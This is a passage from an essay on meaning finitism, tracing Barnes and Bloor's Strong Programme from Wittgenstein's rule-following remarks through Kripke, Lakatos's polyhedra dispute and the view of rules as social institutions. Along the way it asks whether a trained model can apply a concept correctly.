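# Meaning finitism: rules as social institutions, and whether a trained model can apply a concept correctly

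## What did the Strong Programme take from Wittgenstein?

Meaning finitism is a theory of how words and rules get their meaning. The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor developed it at the University of Edinburgh from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951). Its central claim is that the finite set of uses a community has so far accepted for a word does not determine how the word is applied to the next case. On this view, a new application becomes correct through the way other people respond to it. The theory belongs to the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), which studies how people come to accept the content of science as well as how they organise scientific work.

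### The Edinburgh school and its four tenets

Barnes and Bloor met in the university's Science Studies Unit, which began as a teaching department. Bloor told François Briatte in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007) that the biologist C. H. Waddington thought science students needed courses on science and society, and persuaded the university to provide them. David Edge, a former radio astronomer, made the first appointments, hiring Bloor for the philosophy of science, Barnes for its sociology and Steven Shapin for its history. All three were about twenty-four and had to invent their own courses. Barnes had been a research chemist, and Bloor had studied mathematics and philosophy before turning to experimental psychology. Bloor thought this background inclined the group to look for causes where colleagues from the humanities might have looked for interpretations.

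Bloor called the resulting approach the Strong Programme and gave it four tenets in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under causality, sociologists look for the conditions, including social ones, that lead people to hold a belief. Under impartiality, they investigate true and successful beliefs as well as false and failed ones, and under symmetry, they explain both by the same kinds of cause. Under reflexivity, they apply the same method to sociology's own findings.

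The symmetry tenet drew most of the controversy. Earlier writers had tended to explain bad science by social pressure and good science by reason and evidence, which left sociologists able to explain phrenology but not physics. Bloor told Briatte that the tenet calls for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. He said critics had misread it as claiming that all beliefs are equally valid, when nobody could even state it without dividing beliefs into true and false. He also gave evidence a role in science. His encyclopedia entry *Sociology of knowledge* (1998) describes natural reasoning and sense experience as necessary for scientific knowledge but not sufficient, with conventions and institutions supplying part of what is missing.

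Arithmetic is the hard case for a programme of this kind because correct answers seem to need no causal explanation. If a child writes that 2 + 2 = 5, the cause may be tiredness or bad teaching, but if the child writes 4, the sum itself seems to account for the answer. Bloor saw the difficulty and gave later chapters of the 1976 book to mathematics and logic, including one on whether there could be an alternative mathematics. He found in Wittgenstein a general argument that correct calculation needs a cause, just as mistakes do.

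Finn Collin, a philosopher critical of the programme, writes in *Shahryari on Bloor and the Strong Program* (2022) that Wittgenstein's argument about rules entered *Knowledge and Social Imagery* with the second edition of 1991, and that Barnes, Bloor and John Henry developed it under the name of finitism in a 1996 book. Collin is right about *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, but Bloor had already published an article on Wittgenstein and the sociology of mathematics in 1973 and a book on Wittgenstein in 1983.

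### The pupil who writes 1004

In remark 185 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil, who has already mastered the natural numbers, to write other series on command. At the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. He passes exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

The teacher protests that the pupil was supposed to add two. The pupil, puzzled, says he thought that was what he was doing, and he points to the earlier numbers and says that he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples again will not help, because he and the teacher agree about all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand "+2" as other people would understand an order to begin by adding 2 and to make the step larger by 2 each time they pass another thousand. He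 compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

One might reply that the teacher *meant* the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. In remark 186, Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher, in giving the order, also meant that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. Nobody runs through infinitely many steps in giving an order. The teacher may answer that he meant one general thing, that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and that all the particular steps follow from it. But the dispute is about what follows from that instruction at 1000. Wittgenstein grants that the teacher knew 1002 comes after 1000, in the everyday sense that he would have said so if asked. He rejects the further idea that the act of meaning had somehow taken all the steps in advance. He remarks that it would be nearer the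 truth to say that each stage needs a new decision than that it needs a new intuition.

A fuller explanation of the order does not help either. If the teacher adds that the pupil must always do the same thing, the pupil has to know what counts as the same, and he believes he has been doing the same thing all along. Wittgenstein gives the example of a signpost in remark 198. If a traveller doubts which way the arrow sends him, a second sign could explain the first, but he would then have to read the second sign. Wittgenstein writes that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He uses "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another, so each interpretation is one more piece of language that somebody has to apply.

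This regress of interpretations leads to the paradox in remark 201. With enough ingenuity, a person can interpret a rule so that any given action accords with it or, equally, conflicts with it. Accord and conflict then lose their meaning, and the rule does not determine any course of action.

In the same remark, Wittgenstein blames the paradox on the mistaken assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He says people can also grasp rules without interpreting them, and they show this in what they call obeying the rule and going against it from case to case. The traveller goes by the signpost because others trained him to react to signposts in a certain way. But Wittgenstein adds that this training explains only how he came to act as he does. He counts as *going by* the sign because there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In remark 199, Wittgenstein calls obeying a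 rule, making a report, giving an order and playing chess "customs (uses, institutions)". He says it is impossible that only one person ever obeyed a rule, and only once.

In remark 202, Wittgenstein writes that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule." If thinking so were enough, the pupil's confidence would make 1004 correct. Wittgenstein concludes that nobody can obey a rule "privately". Philosophers still disagree about whether this applies to anyone who has always lived alone or only to someone whose standard nobody else could ever check.

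### Kripke's version: 68 + 57

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known modern form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used "+" to mean a different function, "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case, so all her past sums fit both functions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 and that she remembers her past calculations perfectly. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition and not quus. That fact must show why she *ought* to say 125, not just predict that she will. The same doubt applies to ordinary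 words. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "table", which might all along have meant "tabair", a word that covers every table except those at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, together with any chairs there. Philosophers call this doubt rule-scepticism, and after four decades of replies Verheggen considers many of the issues as unresolved as when Kripke raised them.

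### Correctness, and what it takes to follow a rule

Philosophers call the "ought" in the sceptic's demand normativity. Martin Kusch, who defends a view close to Bloor's, defines it in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of his book *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002). He calls a phenomenon normative if it essentially involves two contrasts, one between correct and incorrect and the other between what seems right and what is right. Wittgenstein's pupil shows why the second contrast is needed. Writing 1004 seems right to him, and as long as only his own impression counts, he cannot be wrong.

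Kusch also distinguishes between following a rule and merely acting in accord with it. His example is the rule on the long escalators of the London Underground, which is to stand on the right and walk on the left. Londoners learn the rule from the signs. Many tourists cannot read the signs and have never heard of the rule, but most of them stand on the right anyway. They act in accord with the rule without following it, because a person who follows a rule must at some level know both what she is doing and what she is supposed to do. A film of the escalator might show no difference between the tourist and the Londoner, but if somebody blocked the left-hand side, the Londoner could regard this as a fault, while the tourist would see only a person standing where most people do not.

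For Kusch, people can follow a rule without having it in mind. He and his wife have a rule of going running in the morning, and on many mornings they go without thinking about it. But he does not count mere regularity as rule-following. Instinct and conditioning also produce regular behaviour, but people can break a rule on purpose, and he takes this to show that conditioned behaviour is never rule-following. This fits a little awkwardly with Wittgenstein, who writes so much about training and says in remark 219 that he obeys a rule "blindly". The two positions are compatible if training instils a habit and also brings the pupil into a practice in which people correct one another and hold themselves to what they have learned.

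### Why the problem suited sociologists

Almost everybody who learns "+2" writes 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein notes in remark 240 that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. If the story of the pupil is sound, we cannot explain this agreement in the traditional way, by saying that the rule already contains its own continuation and that people who have understood it follow it as if along rails that run to infinity. The order and the examples up to 1000 fit the pupil's series as well as the teacher's, so they cannot be what makes everyone else agree.

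Something else must explain the agreement, and Wittgenstein's explanations are of a kind that sociologists know how to study. In remark 189 he imagines people who have had the same training and all take the same step when given the order "add 3". For *these people*, he says, the order completely determines every step. He contrasts them with others who would react with perfect certainty, but each in a different way. The words of the order are the same for both groups, and only the people and their upbringing differ.

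Bloor and Barnes thought this closed the gap that arithmetic had left in the symmetry tenet. If the correctness of a continuation does not explain why someone writes it, then writing 1002 after 1000 needs a causal explanation as much as writing 1004 does. Barnes opened the article *Concept Application as Social Activity* with Wittgenstein's remark about teaching words through examples and practice, and Bloor argued for a thoroughly collectivist reading of Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997).

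The step from "not the rule alone" to "society" is less automatic than this may suggest, because human beings share a biology as well as schools, and perhaps most children would incline towards 1002 with very little correction. Collin makes a related point by distinguishing the claim that a community's consensus settles which continuation *counts as correct* from the claim that social factors *cause* what people actually write. Collin finds the first claim in Wittgenstein but denies that the second follows from it, least of all in the form that the Strong Programme's early case studies needed, where class interests or the mood of a period shaped scientific theories. The objection succeeds against any attempt to derive such explanations from the story of the pupil, but it does not refute the claim about correctness. Nor does a shared biology, since it might explain why people write 1002 without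 explaining what makes 1002 right and 1004 a mistake.

The claim about correctness is the one that bears on machines. A trained model is a computer program whose responses to new inputs come from adjusting it on a finite set of examples. After enough adjustment on photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not a cat", for example, the program will label new photographs. The pupil was in a similar position at 1000, where the examples had run out and more than one way of going on fitted all of them. Does meaning finitism rule out in principle that a trained model could apply a concept correctly? Or does the correctness of the model's applications depend, as it does for people, on collective acceptance, which means a community's treatment of them as correct?

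## What does meaning finitism say about using a word in a new case?

The pupil in Wittgenstein's story was given an order, "+2", that seemed to cover cases beyond the examples. People learn most words, such as "dog" or "pendulum", from a few examples without any such order. Barnes and Bloor take this ordinary kind of learning as their model for the use of every term, including those of arithmetic.

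### Learning a word from examples

*The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) describes how a learner is taught the word "pendulum". A teacher points to a few pendulums, such as those in grandfather clocks, and names them. These become the learner's exemplars, the accepted instances with which she will compare later cases. A few are usually enough for her to recognise the familiar kinds, because she already has a natural sense of similarity, which makes some things strike her as alike before anybody tells her that they are. Without it the pointing would be useless, since a teacher who points at a clock's pendulum also points at something brass, something round and something moving.

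Bloor argues that at this stage the learner does not refer to pendulums, because, like Wittgenstein's pupil, she has only her own impression to go by. The teacher supplies the missing standard by correcting her. If she calls a motionless hanging lamp a pendulum, the teacher says no. If she calls a child's swing a pendulum, the teacher may think for a moment and let it pass. Later, other speakers correct her. Each correction adjusts her sense of similarity, until she sorts things much as the people around her do.

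But teachers can give only so many corrections, and no two pendulums are identical. Eventually the learner meets an object that is like all her exemplars in some ways and unlike them in others. A clockwork metronome, for example, has a weight that swings regularly about a pivot, but the visible weight is above the pivot instead of below it. Her lessons didn't cover how much this difference matters, so she has to judge for herself whether to call the metronome a pendulum. If other people go along with her judgement, it becomes one more precedent to compare doubtful cases with.

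Physicists go through the same steps with stricter standards. Bloor borrows an example from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who imagined a textbook table with a theory's predictions in one column and measurements in the other: 1.414 beside 1.418, 1.732 beside 1.725, and 2.236 beside 2.237. Kuhn thought that the table shows students what physicists *count* as agreement, though a student may think it proves that the theory agrees with the facts. The largest gap here is 0.007. Suppose a later experiment gives 2.660 where the theory predicts 2.646. This gap is 0.014, twice as large, and the table contains no rule about how large a gap may be. Kuhn found that the tolerated gap varies a great deal between disciplines and periods. So the physicist has to judge whether 0.014 is close enough for this instrument and this purpose, and colleagues will accept the judgement or dispute it.

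### Hesse's network

Few judgements concern one word alone, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the Edinburgh sociologists a picture of how words are connected. In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), Bloor described an approach to mathematical proof as "finitist", a term he took from Hesse's *The Structure of Scientific Inference* (1974). He also acknowledged that her "network model" had influenced his argument. Kuznetsov, of ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, regards the model as a crucial source for the early Strong Programme. Kusch (2004), in *Meaning Finitism and Truth*, dates Barnes and Bloor's theory of meaning from the late 1970s.

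David Tyfield (2008), in *The impossibility of finitism*, quotes the sociologist Andrew Pickering's summary of the network model. In this model, generalisations of varying certainty link concepts to one another, and the instances people have collected under each term link the network to the world. Hesse denied that the network rests on pure observation words whose application nobody could question.

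A sailor who calls a whale a fish, for example, goes by its shape and habitat, while an anatomist who calls it a mammal goes by its lungs and milk. Both may have looked at the animal equally carefully. If people call whales mammals, they can keep the generalisation that fish breathe through gills, but they have to give up the one that mammals have four legs. If they call whales fish, they can keep the generalisation about mammals but have to give up the one about fish. Deciding how to classify one animal therefore also means deciding which generalisations to keep, and people consider the whole network of generalisations when they decide.

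### The five theses

Barnes, Bloor and Henry condensed the theory into five theses in their 1996 book, and Tyfield lists them. In slightly plainer words:

1. The future applications of a term are open-ended.
2. No application is ever indefeasibly correct, meaning correct in a way that nothing could later overturn.
3. All applications are open to revision.
4. Successive applications of the same term are not independent of one another.
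5. Applications of different terms are not independent of one another.

The history of the word "planet" illustrates all five. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto. Like the nine accepted planets, Eris is round and orbits the Sun. Unlike most of them, it is small and icy and has a long, tilted orbit. Earlier uses of "planet" did not settle whether to call Eris a planet, and in this sense the word's future use was open.

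Astronomers had good reasons for calling Pluto a planet after its discovery in 1930, and textbooks did so for decades. The classification was correct by the standards of the time but defeasible, meaning that the reasons for it could not rule out later grounds for a different decision. Astronomers found such grounds when they discovered many other icy bodies in the same region from 1992 onwards.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. But Pluto had always been an odd planet, and the thesis about revision covers *all* applications. A better test is whether people have ever revised their central examples, and they have. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, and later astronomers reversed all three decisions.

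Pluto also shows how one application of a word affects the next. As long as Pluto was a planet, there was a strong case for calling Eris one too, along with any similar body found later. The decision about "planet" changed the use of other words as well. The astronomers created the category of dwarf planet for Pluto and Eris, and included Ceres, which they had been calling an asteroid.

The new definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, to be round and to have "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit. Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids, so somebody has to decide what counts as clearing a neighbourhood. For a finitist, the definition doesn't settle the matter, because people must still decide how to apply the words in it, and they learned those words from examples too.

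### Is a hollow cube a polyhedron?

Meaning finitism should be harder to defend in mathematics than in astronomy, because mathematicians define their terms more exactly. Bloor chose a case from geometry. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron (roughly, every solid with flat faces and straight edges), where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces.

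A well-known proof comes from the French mathematician Augustin Cauchy. We imagine the cube as an empty rubber box and cut away one face, which leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. We then stretch the rest out flat and draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. This adds five edges and five faces, so the total is 8 − 17 + 10, which is still 1. Next we remove the triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face we cut away brings the total to 2. Nothing in the procedure seems to depend on starting with a cube.

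Mathematicians then found solids for which the sum came out differently. Lhuilier in 1812 and Hessel in 1832 both looked at crystals that sometimes form a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Such a crystal has the vertices, edges and faces of the outer cube, plus the same number around the hollow. Mathematicians later found other exceptions.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
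| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on the middle of one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Two tetrahedra joined at one vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |

Mathematicians agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about whether these things were polyhedra and, if they were, what that meant for Euler's theorem. The philosopher Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold the dispute as a debate among pupils in an imaginary class and named the ways they respond.

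One response is surrender, which means accepting that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and the conjecture is false. A pupil called Delta prefers what Lakatos calls monster-barring. He says the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers definitions that exclude it. One defines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons on which one can get from any face to any other without passing through a vertex. The hollow cube fails this test because no such route leads from its outer faces to its inner ones. Real mathematicians had talked in much the same way. Jonquières, for example, denied that the picture frame was a polyhedron in the ordinary sense of the word.

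Others kept both the theorem and the awkward solids. Exception-barrers restricted the theorem to the solids for which it worked. Monster-adjusters redescribed the solids. Matthiessen, for example, maintained that each had hidden faces and edges that brought the total back to 2 when counted. Still others extended the formula to cover the exceptions. In the extended version, the total is 2 for each separate surface, minus 2 for each tunnel, plus 1 for each ring-shaped face. The hollow cube has two surfaces, so its total is 2 + 2 = 4. The picture frame has one surface with a tunnel, so its total is 2 − 2 = 0. The cube with a smaller cube on top has one surface with a ring-shaped face, so its total is 2 + 1 = 3.

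Lakatos favoured going back to the proof to find the step that fails for the hollow cube. The proof stretches the surface flat after removing a face, but removing a face from the outer cube leaves the inner surface closed. The mathematician therefore adds the hidden assumption to the theorem, restricting it to solids whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

Bloor thinks that in 1811, before Lhuilier looked at his crystals, there was no answer to whether the hollow cube was a polyhedron. Cauchy had used the word for roughly what are now called convex polyhedra. The hollow cube has flat faces like theirs, but differs in having two surfaces. On Bloor's account, a solid becomes a counterexample when mathematicians give it that status. He compares this to a knighthood, since a man becomes a knight through the ceremony and was not one before it.

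John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited the book version of the classroom debate after Lakatos's death, argued in their notes for a more careful version of the claim that the dispute was only verbal. From "all A are B" and "C is A" it follows that C is B, whatever A, B and C stand for, and they thought that every step of a valid proof works this way. Someone who gives "polyhedron" a new meaning can make the sentence false but cannot make the proof invalid. Bloor answered that words like "all" and "if" also have a history of use and that people can stretch them too. He added that mathematicians care at least as much about the concepts they put into an argument as about the inference that joins them.

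He has the stronger position on the concepts. The enlarged formula came out of the dispute over what to call a polyhedron, and it would be odd to say that the people who found it were merely arguing about words. But this episode doesn't support the claim about "all" and "if", because the parties drew the same inferences and did the same subtractions, and disagreed about which solids to do them for.

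### Do social arrangements explain the responses?

Bloor also borrowed a theory from the anthropologist Mary Douglas to explain why some mathematicians barred monsters while others adjusted them. Douglas described societies along two dimensions. "Group" is the strength of the boundary between members and outsiders, and "grid" is the strength of the ranks and roles inside. She argued that people treat things that do not fit their classifications much as they treat people who do not fit their society.

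Bloor expected monster-barring in a small, closed community with few internal ranks, where an anomaly looks like an intruder. A large, settled institution with many ranks has practice in finding a place for everyone, so he expected its mathematicians to adjust monsters or list exceptions. Where roles are rigid but people feel little common loyalty, they may leave a theorem and its counterexample unreconciled. In a competitive setting that rewards new ideas, mathematicians have good reason to turn an awkward case into a better theorem.

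According to Lakatos, mathematicians began to use counterexamples to improve their proofs only in the 1840s, and Seidel was the first to do so openly, in 1847. The theory suggested why this happened so late. Bloor drew on R. Steven Turner's studies of the Prussian universities, which in the eighteenth century were mostly closed corporations that chose their own professors. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reforming ministers took over the appointments and judged candidates by their publications and their reputation abroad. The ministers hoped for wide learning and a sense of the unity of knowledge, but by about 1840 they had a competition in which an ambitious scholar needed to make discoveries.

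The dates fit well, but there is little other evidence. Bloor pointed out that Turner's material covers only Prussia and that Seidel worked in Munich. He also placed some twenty mathematicians on Douglas's two dimensions, but he estimated their positions from the mathematical styles that Lakatos reported, not from records of how they lived and worked. Those placements are predictions that still need checking. Some individuals already seem not to fit. Jonquières barred solids with cavities and tunnels but adjusted cubes with smaller cubes on top, and his social position is unlikely to have changed between the two responses.

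Worrall's reply to Bloor in *The British Journal for the History of Science* (1979), quoted in Aberdein's *Mathematical Monsters* (2019), cites a remark by Henri Poincaré about two older French mathematicians, Hermite and Bertrand, who went to the same school at the same time but turned out quite unlike each other. Worrall also found it implausible that someone as gifted as Poincaré had merely reflected his social circumstances in his response to polyhedra. Aberdein partly defends Bloor, on the grounds that Hermite and Bertrand's circumstances did differ, since only Hermite followed German mathematics closely, and that Douglas later allowed that individuals may rebel against their culture.

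That is sensible about people, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a member of a closed community may either bar monsters or rebel against those who do, neither behaviour would count against Douglas. Bloor instead said that the theory concerns the overall style of public mathematics, not the habits of individuals. Testing this would require comparing many institutions, and his article examines one. The history is also in some doubt, since Aberdein notes that Lakatos took liberties with it. Bloor's explanation is best taken as a conjecture supported by one coincidence of dates. The finitist account of "polyhedron" does not need it, because earlier usage could leave undecided whether a hollow cube is a polyhedron even if Prussian appointments had no effect on how people decided.

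### What does the deciding?

Finitists name several causes that together determine how people apply a word to the next case. A shared sense of similarity is probably the most important, followed closely by habit. Bloor remarks that people grow so used to a word in its usual contexts that there seems to be only one natural way to extend its use.

Finitists call the use of a word open-ended because its earlier applications do not fully determine the next one. They do not claim that people feel free to choose. Someone who sees the neighbour's new cat calls it a cat without deliberating, and would feel she had made a mistake if she called it a dog.

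When something is at stake, goals and interests affect how people apply a word. Barnes cautiously supports the view that people mostly calculate, or follow habits that they monitor and adjust by calculation. A crystallographer has a reason to count the hollow cube as a solid like any other, while someone with a cherished theorem has a reason to exclude it. Authority also matters, because some people's corrections carry more weight than others'.

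*The finitist accountant* (Hatherly, Leung and MacKenzie, 2008) applies meaning finitism to bookkeeping. Accountants have written rules, but like scientists they learn from exemplars how to classify a transaction. The chapter also considers how authority and people's goals and interests affect the classification.

Suppose a company spends £100,000 on a new warehouse roof. If the bookkeeper classes this as a repair, the whole sum comes off that year's profit. If she classes it as an improvement with a life of twenty years, only £5,000 does. The job looks like a repair because the old roof leaked, but it also looks like an improvement because the new roof has insulation the old one lacked. The bookkeeper compares it with jobs she has seen before. Her manager, whose bonus depends on the profit, may be quicker to see an improvement, and the auditor can overrule them both. Once the auditor has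 signed the accounts, the decision becomes a precedent for classing later jobs, such as replacing the windows next year.

The roof did leak, and finitism does not require anyone to doubt it. Bloor insists that the pendulum can be an institution and still have a real swinging object at its centre. In the 1978 article he wrote that no theory could show knowledge to be "purely social", and he traced mathematical ideas to experience of material things. The world causes what people see, and it makes some classifications much more useful than others. But the hollow crystal has both flat faces and two surfaces, and its properties do not determine which of these should count for more.

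The "finite" in meaning finitism refers to the number of occasions on which people have so far used a word and had the use accepted. The name can mislead mathematicians, who use "finitism" for views that reject infinite objects or allow only finite methods of proof. Barnes and Bloor make neither claim, and a meaning finitist can accept that there are infinitely many whole numbers.

### Does "many uses" mean "any use"?

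Tyfield agrees with finitists that nobody can state a rule precisely enough to exclude every deviant reading. But finitists, as he reads them, assume that a meaning must fix either one continuation or nothing, so once they have shown that it does not fix one, they conclude that it fixes nothing. He objects that "many" does not equal "any", since an order that leaves many continuations open may still exclude many others.

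Tyfield supports this with a version of Wittgenstein's example in which a pupil is given the order "+1". If the order could mean anything, it could mean "make porridge", and then nobody would understand it. He argues that a pupil who responds in a deviant way interests us only because we already understand the order in a definite way and are surprised that someone could take it differently. If the order were the nonsense words "trung tring", the pupil might stand on a chair or burst into tears, but we would learn nothing about rules, because we have no idea what the order required. Tyfield applies the same point to precedents, which have to constrain later decisions. He thinks finitists have left them no way to do so.

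The objection would be fatal if Barnes and Bloor held that any use is possible. They don't, though some of their phrases invite that reading. Bloor writes of mathematics that "logically it is totally underdetermined", but on the previous page he grants his opponents that at any given time "there are limits to the amount and direction of concept-stretching". He attributes these limits to habits, vested interests and the difficulty of building up a form of knowledge that people can share, and admits that their exact character is an unsolved problem. So the claim is that logic alone rules out no continuation, although other constraints rule out nearly all of them. Two of the five theses depend on these limits, since one application could not affect the next if every use were equally open.

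The "trung tring" example is a weaker objection to finitism than Tyfield supposes, and it illustrates the theory at least as well as it counts against it. The words have no accepted uses and nobody has trained anyone in them, so a finitist would also expect them to mean nothing. The pupil surprises us because people have long used "+1" and corrected each other's use of it.

Tyfield traces the supposed mistake to extensionalism, which in his sense is the view that a term's meaning is nothing more than its extension, the set of things it covers. His best evidence is the 1996 book's statement that "a class is its accepted instances at a given point of time". Taken literally, this is hard to defend. Wittgenstein's teacher and pupil agreed on every accepted instance up to 1000, so they would have meant the same by "+2" until then, and it would be hard to explain why they then continued the series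 differently. The meaning of "pendulum" would also change every time somebody applied the word to the pendulum of a new clock.

But the passage goes on to describe the instances as resources and precedents for deciding what else belongs in the class. A set of instances becomes a precedent only for people who find some things similar to its members and who care whether others agree. Barnes had also written in 1982 that "an alternative to extensional semantics is essential", and MacKenzie (2009), in *Produire des comptes*, presents finitism as opposed to extensional semantics, the theory that a term has a complete extension, including future cases, before anyone has considered those cases. Tyfield calls the 1982 remark ironic because Barnes goes on to ask what determines whether a concept properly applies to its next instance, and Tyfield thinks only an extensionalist would put the question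 that way. This seems hasty, since anyone who wonders whether a metronome is a pendulum is asking that question, whether or not they accept extensional semantics.

The most serious part of the objection is Tyfield's argument that interests cannot settle what rules leave open, because on the finitists' own account an interest such as making money is one more rule and leaves just as much open. Barnes and Bloor can answer that habits and trained reactions are causes, and that a cause can have an effect without anyone interpreting it. That would explain why nobody answers "+1" by making porridge, but not yet why porridge would be *wrong* rather than just extremely rare. To explain that, finitists look to how people treat one another's answers.

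## What does it mean to call a rule an institution?

Habits and trained reactions can explain why people write 1002 after 1000, but causes alone do not make anything right or wrong. Roughly a quarter of people sneeze when they step into bright sunlight. Their reaction has a cause and most people do not share it, but nobody thinks they are making a mistake. The pupil who writes 1004 is so far in the same position. His training and nature caused him to write it, just as the teacher's caused the teacher to expect 1002. Even if ten thousand other people would write 1002, that would show only that the pupil is unusual, not that he is wrong.

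A person's own inclination can't be the standard either. Barnes points out that someone may have had a bad teacher, or may be colour-blind, and would feel just as certain. Bloor's solution is that rules are institutions, in the broad sense that sociologists apply to marriage and money. He gave the idea a chapter in his 1997 book and later explained it with the example of a coin.

### How a disc becomes a coin

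According to Bloor, a metal disc is a coin because people regard it as one, treat it as one, believe it to be one and refer to it as one. He shortens this to saying that coins are coins because people "call" them coins, where calling includes silent reactions such as handing over a loaf of bread in exchange for one.

The formula looks circular, so Bloor asks what a person refers to when she calls a disc a coin. A baker who does so is referring to the disc's status, which consists in the fishmonger, her landlord and everybody else calling it a coin too. She is not describing the metal, about which she may know nothing. The fishmonger, in turn, is referring to what the baker, the landlord and the others do. Each of them refers to something independent, namely other people's references. But all the references taken together have nothing outside them to refer to. Bloor says of social reality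 that "there is nothing to grasp but the grasping", and he calls this feature self-reference.

Britain's old round pound stopped being legal tender in October 2017, and shops began to refuse it, although the metal had not changed. Being a coin is therefore largely a matter of status. The Royal Mint estimated that about one round pound in thirty had been a forgery. People called these forgeries coins for years, but they were not coins, so Bloor's formula has to apply to the practice as a whole rather than to each disc. The practice may include a test that a particular disc fails. People call something a pound partly because they believe the Mint made it, and they stop when they learn that it didn't.

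The American philosopher John Searle has a better-known theory with a similar core. In his formula, "X counts as Y in C", a piece of metal (X) counts as a pound (Y) in Britain (C) because people collectively accept it as one. Hindriks (2005), in *Rules & Institutions*, argues that the formula leaves out the main thing about a status, which is what people can do with it. He adds a third term, Z, for this conduct. To be money is to be something people can buy and sell with, and to have a driving licence is to be allowed to drive. Bloor's "calling" already covers conduct, and he remarks that lacking anything people call money limits what a person can eat as well as what she can say. But Hindriks's separate term for conduct makes it easier to see whether the circle is vicious.

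### Bootstrapped induction

Bloor explains how a status lasts with the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which he takes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton's example was a run on a bank. Suppose a bank holds £100 million of its customers' money, keeps £10 million in cash and has lent the rest to people buying houses. On an ordinary day the cash is more than enough. Then a rumour spreads that the bank is failing, and customers ask for £20 million. The bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, for less than they are worth, and may really fail, even if the rumour was false when it started.

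Merton applied the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy to things he disapproved of, such as racial prejudice and financial panics. Bloor thinks Merton missed how general the idea is. A sound bank is sound partly because its customers believe it is and leave their money there. In the same way, each person who follows a convention makes it a little more likely that others will follow it.

Barnes had built a general account of society on this mechanism in *Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction* (1983). Induction is reasoning from past cases to the next one. A woman who has seen the sun rise every morning expects it to rise tomorrow, but her expectation has no effect on the sun. If she has seen shops accept a certain disc as payment every day, she expects them to accept it tomorrow, so she accepts it herself today. This gives the next person another reason to expect the same. Barnes compared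 this to people pulling themselves up by their own bootstraps because the belief helps produce its own evidence.

### Is the circle harmless?

A visitor who asks which discs are coins can learn from the answer "the ones people call coins" that she should watch people rather than analyse the metal, though the answer may not seem much help. We can also describe what she will see without using the word "coin". People hand over goods for certain discs because they expect other people to do the same. This description removes the circularity from the definition, but the conduct it describes is still mutually dependent, since the baker's conduct depends on the fishmonger's and hers depends on his. An explanation can include mutual dependence without being faulty, as when we explain that two playing cards stay up because they lean against each other.

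The loop explains how a status persists, but not how it began or why these objects have it, since it would work equally well with other discs or with shells. Bloor discussed the problem of origins in a 2001 chapter, which the blog post *Wittgenstein and the priority of practice* (2021) quotes at length. Training passes on an institution that already exists, so explaining that institution by earlier training leaves its origin unexplained. Bloor wanted an account in which a practice develops before anybody has a theory of it. He thought such an account was possible, but said that somebody would have to work out models of how it might happen.

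We have real cases for money, at least. In prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, cigarettes became a currency. Prisoners first wanted them for smoking. Then non-smokers began to accept them because they could exchange them with smokers, and eventually prisoners quoted prices in cigarettes. Nobody had to invent money first, and there was probably no exact moment when a cigarette became money.

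Bloor also considers whether his account of reference is circular. He holds that people can refer to independent objects only if there are shared standards of correct use, and that these standards exist through self-reference. But to respond when the baker calls a disc a coin, the fishmonger must already recognise the sound of the word, which is a physical event outside him. Each kind of reference seems to require the other first. Bloor replies that the two develop together out of people's simultaneous reactions to their surroundings and to one another.

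This is a reasonable account of how the two could arise, and the cigarettes are a good parallel. But it requires the earliest reactions to be neither correct nor incorrect, and Bloor does not say how much of a pattern there must be before reactions can be either. Coins raise a smaller difficulty because we can describe what people do with money without mentioning correctness, while it is less obvious that we can do the same for correctness itself.

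### The swinging stone

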